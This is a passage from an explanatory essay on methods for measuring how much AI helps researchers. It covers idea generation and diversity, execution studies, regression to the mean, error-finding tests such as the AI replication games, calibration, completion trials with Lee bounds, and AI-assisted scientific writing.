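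Some researchers avoid rating the quality of untried ideas. *LitPivot* (2026) tested a tool that helps researchers develop ideas by showing them related papers and criticism. Two of its authors rated the final ideas, blind to condition, but only on how well the literature supported them. For novelty, feasibility and usefulness, the study relied on the participants' own opinions, because its authors thought outsiders could not reliably judge an idea's significance before it was carried out. The narrow rating is easier to defend, but it measures the quality that the tool was built to improve, and an idea can be better supported by the literature without being a better idea.

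### Good ideas that are all the same

Suppose ten researchers each try a different idea, and each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 65%. Now suppose AI raises each idea's chance to 15%, but the ten researchers come up with only four distinct ideas. The chance that at least one works falls to 48%, even though the average idea is better.

Average ratings cannot detect this loss because raters score each idea separately. A reviewer may reasonably call a proposal novel without knowing that nine other researchers have written the same one. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found that readers rated short stories more highly when the writers had received ideas from a language model, but that those stories resembled one another more.

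*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) points to two reasons language models produce similar ideas. One is fixation, a tendency to stay close to whatever comes up first. The other is that separate answers from one model all draw on the same knowledge, whereas different people know different things. Ideas from different models can overlap too. In the eye study, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, given the same paper about an AI system for diabetes care, both proposed studying whether the system was cost-effective.

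There are several ways to measure variety. *Semantic distance* begins with an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when they differ. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, and averaging the distances between all pairs of ideas in an arm gives that arm's variety.

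The *duplicate rate* is the share of ideas that are too similar to an earlier one. Si and colleagues set the limit at a cosine similarity of 0.8 after looking at examples. By that standard, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas their system generated on a topic were distinct, and new ideas became rarer the longer it ran. The system had even received the titles of its earlier ideas with an instruction not to repeat them. This result comes from one 2024 model answering the same request thousands of times. Fifty researchers using that model would ask it different things and reject some of its suggestions, so their ideas might overlap much less.

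Both measures can rate ideas as similar when only the wording is. Language models tend to reuse phrasing, so an embedding model may rate proposals written with AI as similar even when the experiments differ. It helps to rewrite every proposal in the same style and to have specialists check a sample of the supposed duplicates. The study arms also need equal numbers of ideas on the same questions, since a larger set has more chances to contain a duplicate.

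Sorting ideas into categories depends less on wording. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave language models the same related papers that human researchers had built on, then classified the resulting ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and contribution they offered. The models' ideas covered a much narrower range than the human ones and clustered around combining existing work. This pattern held across several model families and scientific fields. But this study also compares AI with people, so it doesn't show how much variety remains when researchers use AI as one source among others.

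An uplift study that measures variety by comparing pairs of ideas has less data than the number of pairs suggests. Twenty researchers with one idea each form 190 pairs, but one unusual idea affects 19 of them, so treating the pairs as independent would exaggerate the evidence. A safer test is to shuffle the arm labels among the researchers many times and count how often chance alone produces a gap between arms as large as the observed one.

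Real grant applications give some evidence on a larger scale. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined proposals to the US National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It covered 5,700 confidential submissions and 131,000 awards from 2021 to 2025, and linked language model use to less original ideas, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). Northwestern University's *chatbots are changing who wins research grants study finds* (2026) adds that proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win NIH funding, and resembled projects the agency had already funded.

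If AI caused both differences, an evaluation based on funding success would count AI's effect as a benefit even though it makes science as a whole more repetitive. The study can't show whether AI caused them, because it inferred AI use from the text and applicants chose for themselves whether to use it. For example, researchers who prefer safe projects may also be quicker to adopt AI for writing them up.

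### Carrying out the ideas

*The Ideation-Execution Gap*, a follow-up by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, tested whether AI ideas, which had been rated higher than human ones, also led to better research. They recruited 43 researchers and gave each three months to turn an idea from the first study into a short paper with working code. Nineteen received human ideas and 24 received AI ideas, without knowing the source. Each researcher chose topics and was randomly assigned an idea within them, so that people worked on subjects they understood but could not pick the most promising idea.

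The researchers could change experimental details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 new reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project received four or five reviews, on a form similar to the first study's.

| Mean score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
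| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

The scores of AI ideas fell significantly more than those of human ideas on all four measures, even after correction for multiple tests. Human ideas scored lower overall but nearly the same on the other measures. If one set of reviewers was stricter in general, that would affect both kinds of idea, so it can't easily explain the larger fall for AI ideas.

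The human ideas scored higher on every measure in the end, but the study does not establish that they were better. Some of the differences were statistically significant when the analysis treated all 181 reviews as independent, but none were when it used one average score per project.

The extra fall also combines the lead that AI ideas had before they were tried with the deficit they had afterwards. For excitement, 1.25 of the 1.84 points come from the earlier lead and 0.59 from the later deficit. The firm conclusion is that AI ideas lost their lead.

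### Other explanations for the fall

Poor execution of the AI ideas could have produced the same pattern, so the reviewers also rated how faithfully each project followed its original idea. The ratings averaged 6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas. The code scored 3.58 out of 5 for both groups. People working on AI ideas spent about 19 fewer hours than those working on human ideas, but they reported knowing their topics slightly better.

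The researchers made about as many changes to the experiments in human ideas (2.9 per idea) as in AI ideas (3.1 per idea). The changes differed in that the researchers replaced human judging with automatic scoring in six AI ideas, to save time and money. One of these ideas included a plan to recruit native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer in the first study had praised as a possible major contribution. The finished project used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer marked it down for that. Even when the analysis left out all six ideas, ratings still fell significantly further for AI ideas than for human ideas.

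The reviewers' comments suggest a more general reason, which is that before execution they often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that there might be no paper if they didn't. After execution, almost every reviewer considered the results, and many found missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements that nobody had mentioned earlier. Reviewers could have found some problems in the proposals themselves, such as one AI idea's reliance on a dataset that did not exist.

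The sharp fall in novelty scores is harder to explain by disappointing results, which do not make a method less new. Reviewers may have let a poor overall impression lower every score. Seeing the method in practice may also have helped them understand it better and notice how much it resembled earlier ones.

The study was limited to ideas about prompting that could be carried out within three months, so it could not test ambitious ideas with a slow payoff. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not contribute a finished project, nearly all for personal reasons. The people carrying out the ideas hadn't thought of them, and an idea's author might have made it work by changing the method. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the drop in their ratings is weak evidence about ideas from current models.

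### How much a rating predicts

*Predictive validity* is how well a score forecasts a later outcome. In the execution study, it was close to zero for overall scores, with a correlation between scores before and after execution of 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement scores among AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32, so the ideas reviewers found more exciting before execution tended, if anything, to be rated less exciting afterward.

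These correlations are imprecise. The correlation of −0.09 for the 24 AI ideas has a 95% interval from about −0.48 to 0.32, and the interval for the 19 human ideas runs from −0.32 to 0.57. Disagreement between raters also lowers the measured correlations. If a single rater has an ICC of 0.3, with three raters before execution and four or five after it, even a perfect match between an idea's promise and its outcome would produce a measured correlation of only about 0.61. The ratings may therefore predict outcomes better than the raw correlations suggest, but these results give no reason to rely on the ratings.

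For the same reason, subtracting one score from the other in the execution study helps less than it seems to. The paper argues that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes differences in quality between ideas. That works when the earlier and later scores rise and fall together, but here they hardly did, so the subtraction mostly combined the noise of both.

Ideas that people select for their high scores should also be expected to fall, whoever wrote them. Part of any high score is luck, such as drawing generous raters, and the luck does not carry over to the next panel. If *R* is the reliability of the first panel's average, then

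expected new score = average + R × (first score − average).

If three raters with a combined reliability of 0.56 give a pool of ideas an average score of 5, an idea they scored 7 should score about 6.1 with a new panel, even before anyone has run an experiment. This drop is called *regression to the mean*.

Regression to the mean does not explain most of the extra fall of the AI ideas. The AI ideas that people carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 and 5.57 in the two full AI sets. The chosen human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all human ideas. Even if the first scores had been pure noise and every idea had returned to the average of its set, that would account for only about 0.8 of the 1.83 points.

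A different kind of selection may matter more. The AI system chose its entries from thousands of candidates by how good their written descriptions looked, and the first reviewers also judged the written descriptions. This kind of search will turn up some good ideas and some that merely read well. Human writers chose from a handful of ideas, so they had fewer chances to find one whose description was better than its substance.

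The same arithmetic applies to anyone who uses ratings to choose which ideas to pursue. The highest-rated of 100 ideas typically scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If ratings have a correlation of 0.16 with results, that idea's expected result is only 0.4 standard deviations above average. A laboratory that uses AI to generate far more ideas therefore gains little unless it also gets better at choosing among them.

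Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found more evidence that judging research ideas from text alone can mislead. They took 26 ideas that their authors had carried out and paired each with a rewritten version that nobody had tested. A blinded judge who saw only the text preferred the untested version in ten of the 26 pairs. Being able to look up related papers did not prevent the mistake. The tested versions had usually changed in response to results, but a reader can't tell from a finished proposal which details were corrected after an experiment.

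### Newer models and automatic execution

Studies from 2026 with newer models mostly use AI agents instead of human researchers to carry out the ideas. This is far cheaper, but it works only when an agent can run the whole experiment on a computer and the result can be scored with a number.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) had several models propose ways to improve language model training and had an agent implement them. The results depended heavily on the agent. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out its own ideas for one training task, 84% of them ran to completion, compared with 42% when GPT-5 carried out the same ideas. On another task the figures were 90% and 78%. *IdeaScientist* (2026) notes that executing an idea tests the implementer's skill as well as the idea. A fair comparison needs the same executors for both arms, preferably more than one, in case an executor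 suits one arm's style of idea.

The choice between the average and the best result matters here as well. With GPT-5 as executor, the open-weight model Qwen3-235B beat the existing method on both tasks when judged by the best of 50 ideas. That is the right measure for a laboratory that can try all 50 and keep the winner, but the average is more informative for one that can try only two or three.

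Training a model on feedback from experiments can also narrow the range of its ideas, even as their scores improve. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), which summarises this line of work, notes that using results to guide a search can beat standard methods, but training a model to propose ideas that score well can leave it proposing only a few types of idea.

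The tension between novelty and feasibility persists in newer models. Yu and colleagues ran Si and colleagues' idea-generating agent on GPT-5.4 and compared it with the idea stage of The AI Scientist, a system that automates whole research projects. AI graders, which agreed only loosely with human experts, gave Si and colleagues' agent 6.9 for novelty of method and 4.4 for feasibility, compared with 5.8 and 7.9 for The AI Scientist. Both ran on the same model, so how people set up an AI system can affect its ideas as much as the choice of model.

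Results may be quite different in other fields. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-generated economics research with human work, scoring ideas and execution separately. AI trailed by 2.23 standard deviations on ideas and 0.90 on execution, whereas in the 2024 prompting study AI ideas had started out ahead. A good idea in prompting research can be a small, self-contained trick, while a good question in economics may depend more on knowing which data exist and which disputes matter.

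### What an uplift study would need

None of these execution studies includes researchers working with AI. An uplift study would need to pick ideas at random from researchers with and without AI, then have the same pool of people carry them out. If it picked each arm's highest-rated ideas instead, regression to the mean would again lower their scores after execution, and scores would fall further in the arm with the noisier ratings.

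Such a study would be expensive. The 43 projects in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* took about 4,400 hours, and the people who carried them out earned roughly $114,000 at the rates offered ($20 an hour plus a $600 bonus). Forty-three projects were enough to detect that a large lead had collapsed. Detecting a 0.4 standard deviation improvement in final projects from AI access, with 80% power, would take about 150 projects per arm, or about 31,000 hours of work in total. This assumes four or five reviewers per project and a single-rater ICC of 0.3.

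## How can AI help with experiment design and interpretation be measured?

Carrying out hundreds of research ideas is too expensive for most studies. Testing experiment design and interpretation is cheaper because organisers can choose tasks where they already know part of the right answer. They can plant mistakes in a protocol (the written plan for an experiment), use a published paper whose errors they have already found, or generate data from a known effect. When nobody knows the answer, they can compare participants with a panel of experts, or check whether participants were right as often as they expected to be. Some trials instead record who finishes a project, which is easy to score but makes quality harder to compare.

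### Mistakes planted in a protocol

Suppose organisers take a sound protocol for a drug trial and add five flaws. They might remove the control group, make the sample too small, or tell the doctors judging the results who took the drug. Participants then review the protocol with or without AI. *Recall* is the share of the planted flaws that a participant finds, and *precision* is the share of the participant's objections that are correct.

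A study needs to measure both recall and precision because AI makes it easy to raise many objections. If a researcher working alone on a protocol with five planted flaws raises three objections and two are correct, recall is 40% and precision is 67%. If a researcher with AI raises 20 and four are correct, recall doubles to 80% but precision falls to 20%. Somebody then has to read and dismiss 16 mistaken objections, and whether the AI helped depends on how long that takes. Organisers can limit each participant to five objections, ranked by importance. They can also mix in protocols with no planted flaws, since people who know that every protocol contains mistakes will search harder than they would at work.

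Some of the 16 objections may be right, because the original protocol may have had weaknesses that the organisers never noticed. Experts who don't know which arm an objection came from should check it before anyone counts it as a false alarm.

Spotting flaws is only part of experiment design. A participant who notices a missing control group may be unable to devise a good one. Planted flaws also tend to be ones the organisers could think of and describe in a sentence, whereas real experiments often fail for reasons nobody on the team foresaw. Asking participants to write their own protocols is more realistic, but experts then have to rate those protocols, and they tend to disagree.

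AI systems have become very good at this kind of test. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured what share of known errors AI systems could find by themselves in economics papers about the effects of policies. In early 2025, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in papers with a single error. The share found was lower in papers with several errors, which are probably closer to a typical draft.

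If an AI finds 99% of planted flaws on its own, the AI arm's score in an uplift study mostly reflects whether participants pass on what the AI found. The study then needs harder flaws, or several flaws at once, to show whether people and the AI find more together than the AI finds alone.

### The AI replication games

Published papers with known errors are more realistic, because real researchers made the mistakes and reviewers missed them. The organisers have to keep the errors secret, since participants could look up a published correction, and it may be in a language model's training data.

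In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) used such papers in seven one-day events in 2024. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, and each team to one of three arms. Human-only teams could not use AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked, and AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the paper, data or code themselves.

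Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a leading social science journal paper using the original data and code, look for errors, and propose and run two robustness checks. Robustness checks are extra analyses that test whether a conclusion holds under a reasonable change of method. The organisers counted an error as major if it could in theory affect the claims in question.

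| Outcome | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes taken, successful teams only | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as human-only teams, but AI had little room to help because almost all the human-only teams succeeded. Every team in both groups also proposed at least one robustness check that the organisers considered clear, feasible, new and relevant, so that measure could not distinguish the groups either.

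The clearest difference was in major errors. AI-assisted teams found about one fewer than human-only teams, after adjustment for event, software and team composition (95% interval 0.30 to 1.74 fewer). Counts varied widely among human-only teams (standard deviation 2.57), and those working in Stata, a statistics program, found significantly more major errors than all the other groups. A few teams that found many major errors may therefore account for much of the gap.

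The same experiment also measured the share of errors already known to the organisers that teams missed, and found no clear gap between AI-assisted and human-only teams. Teams missed 85% of these errors on average. AI-assisted teams missed 4 percentage points more than human-only teams, with an interval from 5 points fewer to 14 points more. The two measures may differ because a paper with many errors carries more weight in a count than in a share. It is safer to conclude that ChatGPT did not help teams find errors in 2024 than that it made them much worse at it.

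False alarms averaged 0.68 per team and did not differ significantly between arms. For the AI-led teams, this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because many of them reported no errors and so could not have raised a false alarm.

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which predate even the early reasoning models that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested. The AI-led teams' 37% success rate is also a poor guide to what AI could do alone, because people were copying material in and out of a chat window. Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound. In *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026), an automated workflow reproduced results from 87% of 92 political science studies, and the failures came from incomplete materials. The Institute for Replication lists another AI event, on sports and exercise research, for November 2026 on its *Games & Events* page.

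Reproducing a paper's numbers is also a narrower task than interpreting data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 articles that independent teams tried to reproduce. Of these, 58.2% were fully reproducible from the final dataset, but only 28.4% were from the raw data. Turning raw data into a final dataset involves deciding whom to exclude and how to construct each variable. A test that provides the final dataset skips those decisions, although they can change the conclusion.

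### Using AI to find errors for the tests

Finding undisclosed errors in published papers takes skilled people a long time, but AI can now flag many possible errors for them to check. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model on 4,452 replication packages, the data and code that economists publish with their articles. The workflow reran the calculations, compared them with the published numbers, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). Study organisers could pick papers from a list like this instead of searching for errors from scratch.

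A flagged discrepancy may be an error in the paper, such as a miscopied number, but it may also come from a different software version, a missing file or a misunderstanding by the AI. Schwartz and colleagues treat reproduction partly as a check on whether the workflow interprets the original code correctly. They were still improving the workflow based on individual cases, and the computing was less complete for appendices than for the articles. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce social science results, and failures came both from the agents' errors and from papers that left out necessary details.

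A replication that matches the published result can also mislead. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), a human team spent about 45 hours replicating a 1996 sociology paper that did not make clear how its author had built some of the variables. The team noted the risk of "force-fitting", or trying different choices until the numbers agree. Anyone who can see the published result can do this, with or without AI, and may hide a real error by doing so.

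Many real discrepancies are trivial. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, cites an exercise by The Economist and the research-checking firm Refine on 100 papers accepted by top economics journals. AI models and a human reviewer flagged 4,158 issues, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, based on a search for counterexamples to statements in 656 papers. About 6% of the papers had a central claim that needed reworking. Another 30% had an easily repaired error, and 28% had a gap in the wording but a clear intended meaning.

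In some fields, experts can quickly confirm whether a mistake flagged by AI is real. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in familiar areas of mathematics. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. This is good evidence about precision, but recall can't be estimated because nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

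An answer key made only of errors that AI found would favour the AI arm. Participants using a similar model would tend to find the same errors, and the key would leave out any that only a person would notice. That omission could matter because Alexis Akira Toda, in an experiment on economic theory papers also described in Cowen's excerpt, found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but can't yet reliably replace the human judgement that locates one. Organisers can reduce the key's bias by adding errors that people found without AI and having experts confirm every item.

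### Data with a known effect

Interpretation is easier to score when the organisers created the data, because they know the true answer. Suppose they simulate patient records in which a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, and make healthier patients more likely to take it. A simple comparison of patients with and without the drug then shows a difference of 9 points. An analyst who adjusts properly for patients' health before they took the drug should get close to 5.

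Organisers can score how far the estimate is from 5, whether the analyst's 95% interval contains 5, and whether the written conclusion fits the numbers. The conclusion is worth scoring separately because an analyst may run the right analysis and then describe a weak result as proof.

Simulated data contain random noise, so even a perfect analysis won't give exactly 5, and a correct 95% interval misses the true effect in one dataset out of 20 on average. Giving each participant several datasets reduces the influence of luck. Some of the datasets should have no effect, because otherwise an AI that encourages everyone to report an effect will look more useful than it is.

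The main weakness is that simulated data usually contain everything needed to solve the puzzle. In real research, researchers may not have recorded the variable that matters, and the right conclusion may be that the data are insufficient. Some of the 221 tasks in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) come from studies that nobody can reproduce because data are missing. Researchers running an uplift study could likewise remove a crucial variable from some datasets and give participants credit for noticing that it is missing.

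Another option is to use a question that a randomised trial has already answered. Participants get only observational data, in which patients or their doctors chose the treatment, and the organisers compare the participants' conclusions with the trial's result. The data are as messy as in real work. However, the correct answer is less certain, because the trial has its own margin of error and may have studied different patients. Participants or their AI may also recognise the trial.

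### Agreement with an expert panel

Many questions of interpretation have no answer key. Organisers can instead show a set of results to several specialists and ask which explanation the results best support, or which experiment should come next. The specialists answer separately, without AI and before seeing the participants' answers. Organisers then score each participant by how closely their answers agree with the specialists'.

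Disagreement within a panel limits how high anyone can score. If participants and specialists both rate how strongly the evidence supports various claims, a participant with perfect judgement can expect a correlation of at most √R with the panel's average, where R is the reliability of that average. With three specialists and an ICC of 0.3, R is 0.56, so the limit is 0.75. Leaving out one specialist at a time and calculating how well that person agrees with the others gives a realistic standard for comparison.

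Scoring by agreement with the panel also rewards conventional answers. A participant who correctly sees that the usual explanation doesn't fit will lose points if the panel missed it. This could exaggerate uplift, because language models are trained on what experts have written and may steer participants towards the standard view. Organisers can check for this by including some older experiments whose first interpretation later turned out to be wrong, although the correction may be in a model's training data.

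### Confidence compared with accuracy

Researchers interpreting results also have to judge how confident to be. People are *well calibrated* if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Poor calibration wastes money because overconfident teams skip checks they need and underconfident teams repeat experiments that already settled the question.

The *Brier score* measures both accuracy and confidence. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all claims, where *p* is the stated probability that a claim is true and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if not. Lower scores are better.

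Someone who answers 50% for every finding gets a Brier score of 0.25 without reading anything. An analyst who judges 70% of the findings correctly, but always with 90% confidence, gets the same score: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. With 70% confidence, the analyst's score would improve to 0.21. AI could therefore help people judge more findings correctly and still leave their Brier scores unchanged, if it also made them overconfident.

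Researchers can check such forecasts against the results of replication projects, which repeat published studies with new data. In the first round of the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, teams used AI to estimate the probability that published claims would replicate. The organisers said that choosing one constant value for every claim took far fewer resources than building an AI system. Any study of forecasts needs to include that constant guess as a baseline.

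If the replications are still unpublished, nobody can look up the results. In one experiment of this kind, 97 researchers traded on the outcomes of 30 replications in April 2023, in markets with people, AI agents or both. Chocolate Lobster (a pseudonym), Huang and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, that only economics, sociology and psychology had a market without AI. With five claims per field, any comparison of people with and without AI agents covers just 15 claims. The agents were also purpose-built statistical models, not chatbots that researchers could question.

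Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the confidence scores from their AI paper checkers were too poorly calibrated to show when human review was unnecessary. A researcher using such a checker therefore can't save time by reviewing only the findings it marks as uncertain.

Forecasting whether a claim will replicate differs from interpreting an experiment because the forecaster receives a finished claim and predicts a yes-or-no outcome, while a researcher first has to decide which claim the data support.

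### Counting who finishes

Some trials give people a whole project and record whether they complete it. In *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025), 64 junior ophthalmologists (eye doctors) had two weeks to complete a project on automatic cataract recognition. Half could use ChatGPT-3.5. Of the 32 with ChatGPT, 28 finished (87.5%), compared with eight of the 32 without it (25%). Twenty-two people in the ChatGPT group and one in the other group finished without help from an engineer.

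These differences are very large and do not depend on anyone's opinion of the writing. They show that a 2022-era chatbot helped doctors with little technical training complete a technical project. Programming was probably much of the obstacle, so the completion rate is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT improved the doctors' research judgement. The trial was also open-label (everyone knew who had ChatGPT), so some doctors without it may have become discouraged and given up sooner.

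Two weeks later, the trial also tested whether the doctors who had completed a project with ChatGPT could complete a new one without a language model, and 41.2% did. That percentage matches seven of 17 people, so apparently not all 28 of these doctors took part. If the more confident doctors were more likely to try again, the figure overstates how much the group had learned.

Laboratory trials use milestones in a similar way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) recorded whether 153 novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, the participants had to insert a gene into bacteria and get them to produce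 a protein. They passed or failed each day, mainly according to whether the bacteria had grown.

Four of the five participants with ChatGPT o1 and the internet finished within two attempts, as did three of the five with only the internet. A chemical test then found the protein in three samples from the ChatGPT group and two from the internet-only group, so one person in each group had passed every milestone without making the protein. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The groups were too small for the result to establish an uplift or rule out a large one.

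### Why the average finished project can mislead

Completion rates don't measure quality, and comparing experts' average scores for the finished projects can make AI look harmful when it hurt nobody.

Take the counts from the ophthalmologist trial and add invented scores from 0 to 10. Eight of the 32 doctors without AI finish, and each scores 8. In the AI arm, eight doctors of the same kind also score 8. Another 20, who would not have finished without AI, score 5. The AI arm's average is

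(8 × 8 + 20 × 5) / 28 = 5.86.

Finished projects therefore score 2.14 points lower with AI, although nobody did worse and 20 people finished a project they would otherwise have abandoned. Random assignment makes the two full groups of 32 comparable, but not the 28 people who finished with AI and the eight who finished without it.

The times in the replication games have the same problem. The 180-minute average for AI-led teams covers only the 13 that succeeded, so the true gap in speed was larger than the difference between the averages. Comparing the human-only and AI-assisted teams is more reliable because nearly all of them succeeded.

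*Lee bounds*, a method from the economist David Lee, address this problem by asking how AI affected the people who would have finished either way. The method assumes that AI never stops anyone from finishing who would have finished without it. All eight finishers in the control arm would then have finished with AI too. Because the assignment was random, the AI arm should contain about eight people like them, mixed in with 20 who finished only because of AI. The share of AI-arm finishers to set aside is

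(0.875 − 0.25) / 0.875 = 0.714,

or 20 of the 28.

Nobody can tell which 20, so the method calculates the effect at both extremes. If the eight who would have finished anyway are the best in the AI arm, they average 8, and the effect of AI on them is 0. If they are the worst, they average 5, and the effect is −3. The effect on the quality of their work therefore lies between −3 and 0. The true effect here is 0, but an analyst couldn't know that from the scores alone.

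The assumption can fail, because some of the Los Alamos participants said that ChatGPT's long answers slowed them down, and a slower researcher can miss a deadline. The completion rates don't show whether it held, since an AI that stopped two people from finishing and helped 22 others would also produce 28 finishers instead of eight. The range from −3 to 0 also doesn't account for chance. With only eight finished projects in the control arm, a confidence interval around the bounds would be wider than that range.

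The bounds are narrow only when similar numbers of people finish in each arm. If 24 doctors had finished without AI, the analyst would set aside four of the 28, and the AI arm's average would lie between 5.5 and 6.0. Information from before the trial can also narrow the bounds. For example, if the organisers tested everyone's programming skill at the start, they can calculate bounds separately for people with similar skills and combine them.

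This creates a conflict in choosing the task. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that few or none of the control group can complete, because AI has little room to help if everyone succeeds without it. But the control group then produces almost no work to compare for quality. They also recommend splitting the work into independent segments, which eases the conflict. For example, participants who fail to prepare a dataset receive a clean one and go on to the analysis. Everyone then attempts every stage, so the organisers can compare the quality of the analysis across all participants in both groups.

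### Scoring unfinished work as the worst outcome

A simpler solution is to give everyone a score, including those who did not finish. If an unfinished project scores 0, the control arm averages 8 × 8 / 32 = 2.0 and the AI arm averages 164 / 32 = 5.1. The AI arm leads by 3.1 points, whereas it trailed by 2.14 among finished projects. This comparison keeps all 64 people, so it preserves the benefit of random assignment. It measures the effect of AI access on completion and quality combined.

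The result depends heavily on the score for unfinished work. A half-finished project may contain a usable dataset or show that an approach won't work. If each unfinished project gets a 3, the control arm averages 4.25 and the AI arm 5.5, so the lead shrinks to 1.25 points. Even a 0 may be too generous for a finished project with a confident but false conclusion, which can do more harm than no project. Organisers should choose the score before they see any results, and show how the result changes with other reasonable scores.

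Ranking avoids having to choose a score for unfinished projects. The analyst ties all unfinished projects for last place, then calculates how often a randomly chosen person from the AI arm outranks one from the control arm. With the invented scores, the person with AI ranks higher 66% of the time and lower 19% of the time, and the rest are ties. This method assumes only that any finished project is better than an unfinished one. But it would give the same percentages if the 20 extra projects had scored 1 instead of 5, so it can't show whether the work that AI made possible was any good.

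## How can AI help with scientific writing be measured?

Raters usually judge a finished project by reading a paper about it, so their view of the science depends partly on the writing. AI can change how long the author spends writing, how easy the text is to read, and how good the science in it is, and each of these needs its own measure.

Suppose an author uses AI to rewrite an abstract in ten minutes instead of an hour. Readers may also find the abstract clearer, but the experiment is no better. Help with writing can also change the science, because if a chatbot's feedback shows that the data do not support a claim, the author may drop the claim or run another analysis.

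Time is the easiest of the three to record. Noy and Zhang's *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* reports a randomised trial with 453 professionals in which ChatGPT cut the time for general workplace writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%. *The Utility of AI in Writing a Scientific Review Article* reports 114.66 hours for an article written without AI and 219.09 hours for one written with ChatGPT-4. However, an experienced postdoctoral researcher led the article without AI, and a medical student with one previous first-author paper led the other. With only one article per method, the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of experience. The AI-assisted article took longer mainly at the editing stage, so a log that stopped at the first draft would have missed most of the extra time.

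Software can score readability. The Flesch Reading Ease formula is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word),

and higher scores mean easier text. Shuffling the sentences of a paper into random order would leave its score unchanged, so the formula can't show whether an argument makes sense.

### Why good prose tells reviewers less than it used to

Clear writing used to take effort and a good grasp of the subject. Authors who wrote carefully had often done the experiment carefully too, so a busy reviewer could use the quality of the prose as a rough guide to the quality of the science.

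Suppose half of all submissions are sound, and 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the weak ones are well written. A well-written submission then has a 73% chance of being sound. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 90%, the chance falls to 51%, barely above the 50% for all submissions. The writing has improved, but reviewers can hardly use it to tell sound papers from weak ones.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three repositories. They measured writing complexity by reversing the Flesch score. Among preprints posted since 2023, those with more complex writing were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 if no AI use was detected, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores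 for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that complex prose has become a less reliable clue to a paper's quality, but it doesn't show that AI made anyone's research worse. Among AI-assisted papers, the most complex writing may come from researchers who relied on AI most heavily, and their studies may have been weaker to begin with. Also, the Flesch score measures the length of words and sentences, not how good the writing is.

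### Guessing who used AI

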